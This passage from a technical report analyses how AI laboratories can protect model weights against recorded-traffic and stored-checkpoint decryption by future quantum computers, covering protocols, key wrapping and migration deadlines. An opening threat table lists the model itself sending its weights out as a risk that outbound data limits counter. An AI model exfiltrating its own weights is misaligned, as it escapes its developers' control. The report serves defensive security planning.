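| Limit on outbound data | Weights can't leave in a useful time, but small outputs can | An intruder, or the model itself, sending weights out |
| Alarmed conduit | Makes a tap difficult over short distances | Taps on nearby cables |
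| Two encryptors from different suppliers | One more key to break | A flaw in one product |
| FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | None | Faulty or tampered devices |

The physical-media rule is the strongest of these because it leaves an adversary no network traffic to record, but it shifts the risk to the disk and its encryption.

The omission is partly deliberate, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most other cryptographic choices to existing government frameworks. But buying encryptors is one of those measures, and a developer that buys ones without post-quantum encryption in 2026 may still be using them in 2030. RAND's later report on algorithmic insights lists post-quantum encryption at SL4, one level lower. A later version of the SL5 draft should probably require it for every link between sites.

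Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state, even with several encryptors. The risk that recorded traffic will be decrypted later is a good reason for that doubt. They also suggest that encryptors the NSA has certified for classified data may be preferable, if the government is willing to provide them.

The draft covers models that a developer uses internally. A developer that sells access to a model has to put the weights in data centres that customers can reach, and it will usually send the weights there over a network.

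### The layers around one transfer

A checkpoint can travel inside up to four layers of encryption. The program that copies the file uses TLS or SSH. The gateway at the edge of the site may add IPsec, and the routers at each end of the cable may add MACsec. The optical equipment may also encrypt the signal as it turns data into light.

Someone who taps the fibre must decrypt all of these layers, from the outside in, so one quantum-resistant layer is enough to keep the weights secret if it covers the whole stretch where the adversary might be listening. A laboratory in a hurry can start with the layer that is easiest to change, usually TLS or SSH. The outer layers are still worth upgrading because they also protect all other traffic on the link, including old connections not yet migrated.

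### TLS and SSH

In both protocols, the vulnerable step is the elliptic-curve exchange at the start, and the fix is a hybrid exchange that adds ML-KEM. This usually takes only a software update. OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers use, has offered the TLS hybrid by default since version 3.5, released in April 2025. OpenSSH made a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 the default in version 10.0, released the same month. Two servers with up-to-date software may therefore already be protected, even if nobody at the laboratory chose to turn the hybrid on.

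Google began using a hybrid key exchange between its internal services in 2022, before NIST had finished the ML-KEM standard, and Amazon has long offered one for connections to its key-management service. Whether a particular customer's transfer uses a hybrid exchange still depends on the software at both ends.

Cloudflare (2026) reported in April that post-quantum encryption protected more than two-thirds of the TLS traffic that people send to its network. Most of this traffic comes from web browsers, which update themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about transfers between data centres, where a server can run the same software for years. Old servers may still use TLS 1.2, which has no standard hybrid key exchange. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators in its December advisory to move to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.

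### IPsec

With IPsec, a gateway at each site encrypts all the packets going to the other site, whichever program sent them. The gateways agree on keys through a protocol called IKEv2, whose Diffie–Hellman exchange is vulnerable to quantum computers. An attacker who recorded the traffic and broke one exchange could decrypt everything the two sites sent each other until the next exchange.

In the newer fix, the gateways run Diffie–Hellman as before, then run ML-KEM as a second key exchange, and mix both secrets into the session keys. They need two rounds because the opening message should fit in a single network packet, usually about 1,500 bytes, and an ML-KEM-1024 public key alone takes 1,568 bytes. The gateways can split later messages, so the larger key goes in the second round. IETF's *PQC for Engineers* (2025), an early draft of the guide by Banerjee and colleagues, warned that post-quantum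 methods might require this kind of redesign.

Cloudflare made the fix generally available in its IPsec service on 30 April 2026. It combines a 384-bit elliptic curve with either ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024, and Cloudflare has confirmed that it works with Cisco's 8000 series routers and Fortinet's firewalls running recent software.

This was about four years later than for TLS. According to daily.dev's summary of Cloudflare's explanation, part of the delay came from the IPsec community's interest in quantum key distribution, which uses physics instead of mathematics to agree on keys. Suppliers had also begun selling gateways with additional key exchanges before agreeing on which methods to use. Two gateways that support additional exchanges may therefore have no post-quantum method in common, so a laboratory has to test the actual pair.

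The older fix is a pre-shared key, a long random secret that engineers load into both gateways in advance. The gateways mix it into the session keys, so an adversary who breaks the Diffie–Hellman exchange still lacks a secret needed to derive them. Cisco (2026) describes this as the US government's minimum for quantum resistance under its previous set of approved algorithms. Cisco supports it in its ASA firewalls and IOS-XE router software.

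This differs from the pre-shared key that many IPsec connections already have. Ordinary IKEv2 uses that key only to verify each gateway's identity, not to derive the session keys. A company that sees "pre-shared key" in its settings may wrongly conclude that recordings of its traffic are safe.

Pre-shared keys are also awkward to manage. If every pair of sites has its own key, 20 sites need 190 keys. Engineers also have to deliver them safely. If they send a key over a classical SSH connection that the adversary is also recording, the adversary can later recover the key and decrypt the traffic.

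### MACsec and optical lines

MACsec encrypts data between two directly connected devices, such as the routers at each end of a leased fibre. If both devices hold a pre-shared key, they need only symmetric encryption, so a quantum computer has no key exchange to break. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all use pre-shared keys for MACsec on the dedicated lines that customers rent to connect to their clouds. These links are among the few that were quantum-resistant before any effort to migrate them, provided that the keys are random, long enough and safely delivered.

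Devices can instead identify themselves with certificates. They then get their master key from a TLS handshake, which is vulnerable unless it uses a hybrid exchange.

Pre-shared keys in MACsec don't provide forward secrecy. The devices change their session keys regularly, but they send each new one encrypted under a key derived from the pre-shared key. Someone who steals the pre-shared key in 2030 can decrypt any traffic recorded while that key was in use. The laboratory therefore has to replace these keys often and destroy the old ones.

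MACsec protects data only while it is on the cable. Each router decrypts the data before passing it on, so hackers who have taken over a router, as in the campaign that the NSA, CISA and FBI described, can copy it there. Any TLS or IPsec encryption inside the MACsec layer would still be in place.

Optical encryption works similarly, but one step closer to the fibre. A card at each end encrypts everything on one wavelength of light, often hundreds of gigabits per second. The two cards typically agree on an AES key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which is again the vulnerable step. Depending on the product, the fix is either new firmware that adds a post-quantum exchange or a key supplied from outside. Most of these systems are proprietary and need the same supplier's cards at both ends, so the laboratory depends on that supplier's schedule for the fix.

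### What the fixes cost on 2 terabytes

| How the 2 terabytes travel | Fix | Extra key-exchange data |
|---|---|---|
| One TLS 1.3 connection | Hybrid with ML-KEM-768 | 2.3 kilobytes |
| 64 TLS 1.3 connections | Hybrid with ML-KEM-768 | 145 kilobytes |
| SSH, new exchange every gigabyte | Hybrid with ML-KEM-768 | 4.5 megabytes |
| IPsec, one key exchange | Added ML-KEM-1024 | 3.1 kilobytes |
| MACsec | Random pre-shared key | None |

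These figures count only the ML-KEM keys and ciphertexts, not the packet headers around them. Ordinary encryption adds far more data. MACsec typically adds 32 bytes to each packet, or about 43 gigabytes for the whole checkpoint. Adding ML-KEM to IPsec also requires an extra round trip, which takes perhaps 60 milliseconds in a 27-minute transfer.

WWT, which sells network equipment, likewise finds that the extra computation is minimal and happens only when the connection is set up. It considers message size the main drawback on long-distance networks. The larger messages can matter to a company with thousands of short connections over poor lines, but a laboratory sending a few very large files will not notice them.

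### Hardware, validation and the inventory

Someone can update a server in an afternoon, but encryptors and optical cards often stay in service for many years. Some don't have enough memory for post-quantum methods, and some suppliers no longer update their older products. The NSA has warned that even some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). CISA publishes a list of product categories that use post-quantum standards, according to ExecutiveGov. The list helps buyers, but they still have to check the particular model and firmware.

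A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a specific version of a product, so when a supplier adds ML-KEM, an accredited laboratory has to test the new version and NIST has to review the results. This can take more than a year. Until then, an AI laboratory that follows the SL5 draft may have to choose between a validated encryptor whose key exchange is vulnerable to quantum computers and an updated one without a certificate. It can still protect recorded weights from later decryption by keeping the validated encryptors and running hybrid TLS inside their encrypted connection.

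The laboratory first has to know which connections it has. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's six-step list begins with an inventory of cryptography. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) similarly tells federal agencies to base their migration on proper records of their equipment and suppliers.

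To protect only its weights, the laboratory can start by finding every system that holds a copy and tracing how each copy got there. Copies made through the official release process are easy to trace, but checkpoints also reach backup sites, test clusters, outside evaluators and researchers who want to debug a failed run, sometimes through a script that one engineer wrote years ago.

The SL5 task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to its highest level within six months of deciding to. Six months is plausible for software settings, but not for encryptors that a laboratory still has to find, replace and validate.

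### When a connection quietly falls back

Even after migration, a connection can fall back to the old key exchange. At the start of a TLS connection, the client lists the key exchanges it supports and the server picks one. Most clients offer both the hybrid and plain X25519 so that they can still reach old servers. If the server supports only X25519, the connection uses that, and the checkpoint transfers at the usual speed with no error message.

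An attacker can't normally cause this by altering the list, because the TLS 1.3 handshake lets both machines detect the change. It is more likely to happen by accident, such as when an engineer restores an old configuration or deploys a program with an outdated library. A security proxy between the sites may also end the hybrid connection and open a classical one for the rest of the route. IPsec has a similar weakness if the engineers configure the new pre-shared key as optional, and some MACsec devices have a setting that lets traffic through unencrypted when they fail to agree on a key.

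A laboratory often controls both ends of a transfer, so unlike a public website that has to support old browsers, it can remove the classical methods from the links that carry weights. This makes delays more likely, because a misconfigured connection then fails and somebody has to fix it before the weights can be sent. Thiergart and colleagues face the same problem with encryptors that stop all traffic when something goes wrong, and they list how to provide backups for these encryptors as an open question.

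The laboratory can also monitor its own lines for the vulnerable sessions that an adversary would choose to store. Since version 10.1, OpenSSH has warned users when a connection isn't post-quantum, but the warning helps little if a script starts the transfer and nobody reads its output.

### The same weights through a partner

Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run the models in their own data centres. Each site has the same weights, so an adversary who records one badly protected transfer and can decrypt it does not need to break the others.

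Suppose a developer and its partners send a new model to 40 sites, and each transfer independently has a 99% chance of using a hybrid exchange. The chance that all 40 do is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so in about one release in three, at least one copy would go out over a classical connection.

Partners may also make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up half a terabyte instead of 2 and often works nearly as well. A thief can record and use such a copy more easily, so it needs the same protection as the original.

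A partner that migrates late can undo most of the benefit of a laboratory's early migration. If the laboratory finishes in mid-2027 but a partner that receives every new model takes until mid-2029, a break of the old encryption at the end of 2029 still exposes a six-month-old model.

Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, advises organisations to find out their cloud provider's plans, according to Otto. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that publicly backed the NSA's call for a faster migration. Their support makes them more likely to migrate soon, but a developer needs a contract that names the permitted key exchanges and covers copies between the partner's own regions. The SL5 draft already requires a developer's main hardware contractors to pass its security requirements on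 to their subcontractors, and this rule could serve as a model.

### Quantum key distribution

Some suppliers propose replacing the mathematical key exchange on these links with quantum key distribution (QKD). In the best-known version, the sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two encodings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon in one of two ways, also chosen at random. They then publicly compare their choices, but not the bits, and keep the half of the bits for which the choices matched.

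An eavesdropper who measures the photons has to guess too. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess disturbs the photon so that the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time. A quarter of the kept bits would therefore be wrong. If the sender and receiver compare 100 of them, the chance that such an eavesdropper causes no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in 3 trillion.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is attractive for long-lived secrets because it sends no key share that someone could record and break later, whatever advances are made in mathematics. But QKD produces only the key, and AES normally still encrypts the data. Using QKD bits as a one-time pad for the 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about six months at a megabit per second.

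NSA's *Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography* advises against QKD for national security systems unless suppliers overcome several limitations:

- It doesn't prove who is at the other end, so the two sites still need signatures or pre-shared keys.
- It needs special hardware, which engineers can't add as software and can't easily upgrade.
- Long routes need relay stations that hold the key, and anyone who gets into a relay can read it.
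- Its security depends on the actual devices as well as on physics. In 2010, researchers showed that they could control the detectors in commercial systems with bright light.
- An attacker can stop the key exchange simply by disturbing the line.

Relays are necessary because fibre absorbs light. About 1% of photons get through 100 kilometres of fibre, but only one in 10²⁰ gets through 1,000 kilometres, so a source that sends a billion photons a second would deliver one about every 3,000 years. Ordinary amplifiers can't make up for the loss because they can't copy a photon's state without disturbing it.

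In *Applicability of QKD*, Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues (2023) dispute the NSA's scepticism and emphasise that QKD's security is provable. They work for Terra Quantum, a quantum technology company. The objection about identity is weaker for recorded traffic, because forging a signature later doesn't reveal an old key. The objections about relays and real devices are harder to answer.

Others see room for both technologies. *Towards Quantum-Safe Networking* (Naegele-Jackson, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for European research networks to add post-quantum cryptography and QKD in stages. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI accepts a few niche uses of QKD, such as an extra layer on point-to-point links, but far prefers post-quantum algorithms. It also warns against spending money on QKD that organisations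 need to counter current threats, which overwhelmingly don't exploit weak cryptography.

QKD makes most sense on links like a short fibre between two of a laboratory's own data centres, but even there a courier could deliver keys cheaply on a memory stick. A different 32-byte key for every minute of the next ten years takes up about 170 megabytes. These keys don't depend on public-key mathematics either, although someone who secretly copied the stick could read everything. If the laboratory trusts a courier with the keys, it can also send the weights by courier, as the SL5 draft requires for the most sensitive models.

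## Encrypted checkpoints in storage

Laboratories also keep checkpoints for months or years, often in a cloud provider's data centre. Someone tapping a fibre has to be listening during the transfer, but an intruder with access to the storage can copy a checkpoint at any time until the laboratory deletes it. If the checkpoint is encrypted with AES-256 and the intruder doesn't get the key, whether they can ever read the file depends on how the laboratory protected that key.

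### Envelope encryption

Cloud storage usually protects a file with two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key.

1. The laboratory's software asks the provider's key management service for a data key. The service generates 32 random bytes and returns them twice, once in plain form and once wrapped with the master key.
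2. The software encrypts the checkpoint with the plain data key and then erases that key.
3. It stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted file.
4. To read the checkpoint later, it sends the wrapped key back. The service checks that the account has permission, unwraps the key and returns it.

The master key never leaves the service's tamper-resistant hardware, which processes 32 bytes instead of 2 terabytes. The laboratory can also replace the master key without re-encrypting the whole file.

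An intruder who copies the bucket usually gets the wrapped data key too. If they have also stolen the login of someone who is allowed to use the master key, the key service will unwrap the data key for them, so they don't need a quantum computer. Later decryption is a concern when the intruder got into the storage but not the key service.

### Grover's algorithm against AES-256

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, encrypts data keys with 256-bit AES master keys. An intruder who copies an encrypted checkpoint therefore gets nothing that Shor's algorithm can attack, and has to find a 256-bit key among 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities.

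Grover's algorithm reduces the search for an AES-256 key to about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps, which is π/4 times the square root of the number of possible keys. In each step, the quantum computer runs AES on all the candidate keys in superposition and tests them against a part of the file that the intruder can guess, such as its standard header.

Time is a bigger obstacle to this attack than the size of the quantum computer. *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (2019) describes a circuit for testing keys that uses 2,305 logical qubits, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* cites an estimate of 6,681 for the whole attack. Breaking an elliptic curve takes about 1,200 to 1,450. But the 2019 circuit has 126 layers of its slowest gates, and the layers must run one after another. At one microsecond per layer, a speed that Valsorda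 considers generous to the attacker, the search would take about 10²⁷ years.

As with AES-128, extra machines help little and add to the total work. Suppose a lock has a million possible codes. One quantum computer needs about 1,000 steps to find the right one (ignoring the factor of π/4). If 100 quantum computers split the codes equally, each has 10,000 to search and needs about 100 steps, so the total rises from 1,000 steps to 10,000.

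*Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (Karagiannis, 2026) uses proof-checking software to derive the general rule that finishing c times sooner takes at least c² machines and c times as much total work. The derivation assumes a limit on parallel quantum search that Christof Zalka proved in the 1990s. Cutting the time from 10²⁷ years to ten requires a c of 10²⁶, so the intruder would need about 10⁵² quantum computers, nearly a hundred times the number of atoms in the Earth.

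Under a time limit, a longer key also adds more security than the square root suggests. *Quantum Circuit Realization and Grover Cryptanalysis of the Hybrid ARX-SPN Cipher GFSPX* (2026) gives NIST's benchmarks for the number of gates times the number of sequential steps as 2¹⁷⁰ for AES-128 and 2²⁹⁸ for AES-256. That is an increase by a factor of 2¹²⁸, compared with the 2⁶⁴ that the square root implies. The increase is larger because an attacker who can't wait longer has to add machines, and finishing the search n times faster takes n² machines. AWS therefore underestimates its 256-bit keys when it says that quantum attacks reduce them to 128 bits of security.

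AI models have recently found better ways to run Grover's algorithm in parallel, but Karagiannis calculates that these methods give no advantage against a single key. They could help slightly if the intruder had stolen many files and needed to decrypt only one of them. Having a thousand files would reduce the number of machines needed from 10⁵² to 10⁴⁹ at best, and the new methods would cut that by about a third.

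Older checkpoints encrypted with AES-128 aren't urgent either, since a quantum search for a 128-bit key is also out of reach. NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), is about moving to new signature and key-establishment methods. Several agencies still recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. It adds little overhead for new files and makes sense for a model trained on classified documents.

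### The attack on seven rounds of AES-128

These calculations assume that AES has no flaw that lets an attacker avoid searching through the keys. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 for AES-128 and 14 for AES-256, and cryptographers look for flaws by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had made 200 to 800 times faster, but it covers only seven rounds.

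It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by using a lot of memory. The attacker first fills a huge table with fingerprints of how data can look partway through the cipher. They then guess part of the key, calculate a fingerprint from real encrypted data and look for it in the table. A match suggests the guess was right. In one stage of the older attack, the attacker had to try 256 values and look up a fingerprint for each. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but other improvements made up for some or all of the extra time, depending on how one measures the running time.

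The attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the victim must also use the same key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks that the attacker chooses. With envelope encryption, the software typically encrypts one file with a data key and then erases the key, so the intruder can't get any more blocks encrypted with it. The stolen checkpoint was also encrypted with 14 rounds, twice as many as the attack covers.

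The result is more informative about AI models than about the safety of AES. Claude first replied that there was nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. It found the new fingerprint after three days of work on the seven-round version. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, because nobody can run the attack to test it.

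Mythos Preview has done better against less-studied ciphers. It can recover the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer if the cipher runs only 13 of its 24 rounds. The full version is still safe, but a laboratory whose backup software uses an unusual cipher has good reason to switch to AES.

### Data keys wrapped with a public key

Some backup programs wrap the data key with an RSA or elliptic-curve public key instead of an AES master key. The advantage is that a server with only the public key can write backups but can't read them. A laboratory can also encrypt a disk for a partner this way without first agreeing on a secret.

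The RSA example in Barzen and Leymann uses a public key consisting of the numbers 2773 and 17. If the data key for such a copy is 920, the backup program computes 920¹⁷, divides by 2773 and stores the remainder, 948, next to the file. The owner recovers the data key with the private number 157, because dividing 948¹⁵⁷ by 2773 leaves the remainder 920.

The intruder has 948, 2773 and 17. Once a quantum computer has factored 2773 into 47 and 59, they subtract 1 from each factor and multiply the results, which gives 46 × 58 = 2668. They then need a number that, when multiplied by 17 and divided by 2668, leaves a remainder of 1. An ordinary computer can quickly find this number, which is 157 because 17 × 157 = 2669. They can now unwrap the data key and decrypt the checkpoint without breaking AES-256.

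Public-key wrapping usually lacks forward secrecy. A laboratory may use the same public key for years, and an attacker who breaks it can decrypt every checkpoint whose data key it wrapped. The quantum computer that Gidney describes could open an archive protected by RSA in under a week. If the rumoured attack on elliptic curves is real and covers the curve in question, an attacker could decrypt the whole archive for $100 million, the same amount needed to decrypt a single recorded TLS connection.

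### Data keys that crossed the network

Even when the master key is an AES key, the data key may have been exposed on its way to the laboratory, because the key service sends it protected only by TLS. If that connection used only a classical key exchange, anyone who recorded it can later recover the 32-byte key with a quantum computer and decrypt the stolen file. This attack is suited to a state because it requires both the recording and the file. However, the recording is only a few kilobytes and much easier to smuggle out than a recorded checkpoint.

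The laboratory often lets the provider encrypt the checkpoint when it arrives. Only TLS then protects it on the network, so an attacker who records the upload could recover the weights if they can later break the TLS encryption.

Some organisations create their own master keys and import them into the cloud. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* tells customers to wrap the key with an RSA public key, either directly or through an AES key. The wrapped key is sent over TLS, so an eavesdropper has to break both layers, and a hybrid TLS connection protects the key even though the wrapping uses RSA. A copy of the wrapped key on an engineer's laptop is protected only by the RSA wrapping. An imported master key is a particularly good target because it unwraps every data key under it.

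| How the intruder could get the data key | What they need besides the bucket | What has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrap it from an AES-256 master key | Nothing | AES-256 |
| Unwrap it from an RSA public key | The public key | RSA |
| Unwrap it from an elliptic-curve public key | The public key | That curve |
| Read it from a classical TLS session | A recording of the session | The session's key exchange |
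| Read it from a hybrid TLS session | A recording of the session | X25519 and ML-KEM |
| Unwrap it with a master key imported under RSA over classical TLS | A recording of the import | The session's key exchange and RSA |

More than one row can apply to the same checkpoint, and the intruder will use the easiest.

### What rewrapping can repair

A laboratory that finds an RSA-wrapped data key can unwrap it and rewrap it with an AES master key or ML-KEM. This takes a moment because the 2-terabyte file doesn't need to be re-encrypted. Anyone who copies the bucket afterwards will find only the new wrapped key there, if the laboratory also deletes the old one from earlier versions of the bucket and from backups.

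Rewrapping doesn't protect a copy that an intruder has already taken together with its RSA-wrapped key. To decrypt that copy, the intruder only needs to factor the RSA modulus, which the laboratory can't change after the theft. Destroying the RSA private key doesn't help, because a quantum computer can calculate it from the public key. If someone breaks RSA three years after the theft, the intruder gets a three-year-old model, even if the laboratory rewrapped its keys within a month.

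The laboratory can still protect the weights if the intruder got only one of the two parts. If the intruder copied the file but the wrapped key was in a separate database, the laboratory can destroy every copy of that wrapped key. If the intruder copied the wrapped key but not yet the file, the laboratory has to encrypt the checkpoint again with a new data key, because rewrapping would leave the data key unchanged. This is a small job for 2 terabytes. The laboratory often won't know what the intruder took, so encrypting again is the safer choice for recent models.

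If the master key is an AES key, the laboratory can also destroy it. Hacking the key service after that won't let anyone unwrap the data keys, so stolen checkpoints stay encrypted unless their data keys leaked some other way. The laboratory must first rewrap the data keys of any checkpoints it wants to keep under another master key. By default, Google Cloud destroys a key 30 days after the request, according to its *Cloud KMS release notes*.

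A thief can still steal a 2025 backup in 2028, along with its RSA-wrapped key, whereas a 2025 transfer that nobody recorded is no longer at risk. This hardly matters for most old models, because their weights are worth little by then. It does matter for models trained on private documents, and for archives where the laboratory used the same public key for old and new checkpoints. Deleting unneeded backups takes less work than rewrapping their keys.

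### What a laboratory should check

The work is mostly a search for public keys in places where people expect only AES:

- **Wrapping in the laboratory's own software.** Backup programs, encrypted archives and disks for outside partners are the likeliest places. Since July 2026, Google's key service has had a dashboard that shows which of a customer's public-key pairs are vulnerable to quantum computers. It can't find a key that an engineer's script keeps somewhere else.
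- **Imported master keys.** The simplest fix is to let the cloud service generate a new master key, which then never has to travel. Google has offered imports with ML-KEM as a preview since 6 August 2026, but Google Cloud's *Quantum-safe key import* limits them to keys that it protects in software, so they don't work for keys in dedicated hardware.
- **Connections to the key service and the storage.** AWS supports hybrid key exchange for both, but AWS notes that customers of its S3 storage must update their own software to use it.

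Replacing RSA wrapping with ML-KEM is possible on both services but still takes some work. Google made ML-KEM generally available in its key service in July 2026 (Etemad, 2026). AWS also offers ML-KEM keys but has no single command yet that encrypts data with one, according to its *Post-quantum keys in Amazon KMS*. The customer's software has to use ML-KEM to produce a shared secret and then encrypt the data key with AES. AWS is waiting for an internet standard that combines these steps. Most checkpoints don't need ML-KEM wrapping, because an AES master key inside the service is enough unless the computer that writes the backup must be unable to read it.

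AWS customers can also check whether past requests to the key service were safe, because the service's logs record the key exchange used for each direct request. Customers can set an alarm for any request made without ML-KEM. The logs leave out the data keys, so after an alarm the laboratory has to compare the logged time, account and master key with its own records to work out which checkpoint was exposed. It can then re-encrypt that checkpoint with a new data key, but this helps only if nobody has copied the old file.

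## Executive Order 14412 and the laboratories' 2027 target

A laboratory can make most of these changes itself, so the main decision left is when to make them. Governments and companies have set deadlines between 2027 and 2035, mostly to protect data that stays sensitive much longer than a model's weights do.

### What the order requires of federal agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. It gives federal agencies until 31 December 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, and until 31 December 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures. It covers "high value assets", which the agencies designate themselves, and "high impact" systems, where a breach would do severe harm.

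Two days later, the White House budget office issued detailed instructions that give the remaining federal systems until 2035. The order moves the deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for the most sensitive systems, although Otto describes the change without that limit.

Agencies should also prioritize systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. Most model weights would rank low by that criterion. If a model's value halves every 12 months, weights sent at the end of 2026 would keep only about a tenth of their value in 2030.

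### Whether the order applies to AI developers

The order doesn't mention AI developers, but it could affect them through federal contracts. The council that writes the government's purchasing rules has until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define "covered", and the final rule may differ from the proposal.

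A developer that sells models to agencies is probably a contractor, but security rules for contractors often cover only the systems that hold government data. Such a rule would apply to the servers that answer an agency's questions, but it might not apply to the link that carried the same model to a commercial data centre. An adversary who recorded the traffic on that link would get the same weights.

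The federal migration may also benefit AI developers through their cloud companies. The budget office's guidance puts CISA and the Pentagon in charge of migration at government-authorised cloud providers, some of which also host AI models. Developers benefit if a provider upgrades the network that all its customers share, but not if it upgrades only its government regions. For Amazon's S3 storage, AWS lists hybrid key exchange in both commercial and government regions.

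The order also requires agencies to help critical infrastructure operators plan their migration, but it sets no deadline for those operators. NIST has until 19 December to speed up its validation of cryptographic products. Faster validation would help any laboratory waiting for a certified encryptor, whether or not it sells to the government.

A developer without federal contracts therefore gets no deadline from the order.

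### The NSA, NIST and other governments

The NSA sets separate rules for national security systems, which include the classified networks where the US military has agreed to use commercial AI. According to NSA (2026), new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out equipment that can't. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the date by which all national security systems must be quantum-resistant. Stern (2026) traces that date to a 2022 presidential memorandum. The 2030 and 2035 deadlines are compatible because a device can support the new methods for years before anyone turns them on.

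NIST's final transition report, from October 2026, keeps 2035 as the last year in which its standards will allow RSA and elliptic curves. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the report also deprecates them at every key size after 2030. Deprecated methods are still allowed, but whoever uses them accepts the risk. NIST may soon shorten this schedule because of the weaknesses that AI models found.

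Britain has a similar timetable, with an NCSC date of 2035 for key sectors, according to Computer Weekly. Even after the December warnings, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, recommended a "measured approach" for most users. The EU's coordinated roadmap sets a target of the end of 2030 for high-risk uses. Australia aims to complete its transition by 2030, and Canada's dates are 2031 and 2035, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. China was still collecting proposals for its own algorithms in June 2026.

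None of these dates is early enough for state secrets if a quantum computer arrives in 2029.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have the earliest target. They moved it from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They don't define "critical" or mention links that carry model weights. Those links probably count as critical, since weights are among the most valuable things the companies own.

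Their models also run in other companies' data centres, so those companies' dates matter too.

**Google** has set a 2029 target for the whole company and earlier ones for its cloud division. Ivezic's *Google Cloud Put Dates on Its PQC Migration* (2026) reports that Google Cloud wants to end the risk from recorded traffic by the end of 2027 and to finish signatures and key management a year later. It finished upgrading the protocol for its internal traffic in 2025. eWeek's *Google Cloud’s 2029 Quantum-Security Roadmap* lists private lines, cloud storage and data transfer services among the work due by the end of 2027, and a developer would probably use these to move a model. Some hardware may take until after 2029.

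**Microsoft** moved its target from 2033 to 2029 in June. Microsoft (2026) puts network traffic first, then stored data, then certificates and code signing.

**Amazon** has given no completion date. AWS's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* ranks its work by urgency and puts the encryption of public connections ahead of signatures.

Oracle joined Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other companies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports a faster migration but contains no date.

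None of these plans mentions transfers of model weights. Google comes closest by saying it will extend post-quantum protection to its AI services, but that might cover only the connections between users and models.

A developer's transfers also do not automatically become safe on a provider's date. Ivezic cites measurements by Wiz, a security company that Google owns. In May, all the Google Cloud API servers that Wiz scanned supported hybrid key exchange, compared with about 13% of Amazon's and none that it could identify at Microsoft. Google has an interest in that comparison, and the scan covered only servers visible from the internet. More importantly for a developer, Wiz also found that even on Amazon services that supported hybrid key exchange, only about 10% of requests used it, because the customers' own software was out of date.

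### What each deadline would mean for weights

The table shows how much value the newest exposed model would have left for each migration date, if the laboratory sent that model just before it finished migrating. It assumes that a model's value halves every 12 months and counts "2029" as the end of that year.

| Migration finished | Break at end of 2029 | Break at end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 18% | 0.1% |
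| End of 2027 (Google Cloud, recorded traffic) | 25% | 0.2% |
| End of 2029 (Google and Microsoft) | 100% | 0.8% |
| End of 2030 (main federal systems, contractors) | 100% | 1.6% |
| End of 2035 (NIST's last date) | 100% | 50% |

If the break comes in 2036, finishing in 2027 instead of 2030 saves less than 2% of one model's value. If it comes in 2029, the federal deadline is too late to protect even the current model. For model weights, the case for the laboratories' 2027 target therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of an early break.

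### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

A thief who wants a frontier model has quicker options than waiting for a quantum computer. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, which it calls attack vectors. They fall into nine categories:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
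| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
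| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Recording a transfer belongs under "eavesdropping and wiretaps" in RAND's list. RAND lists weak encryption separately, and only as a way to defeat the access control system. The list has no entry for recording traffic now and decrypting it years later.

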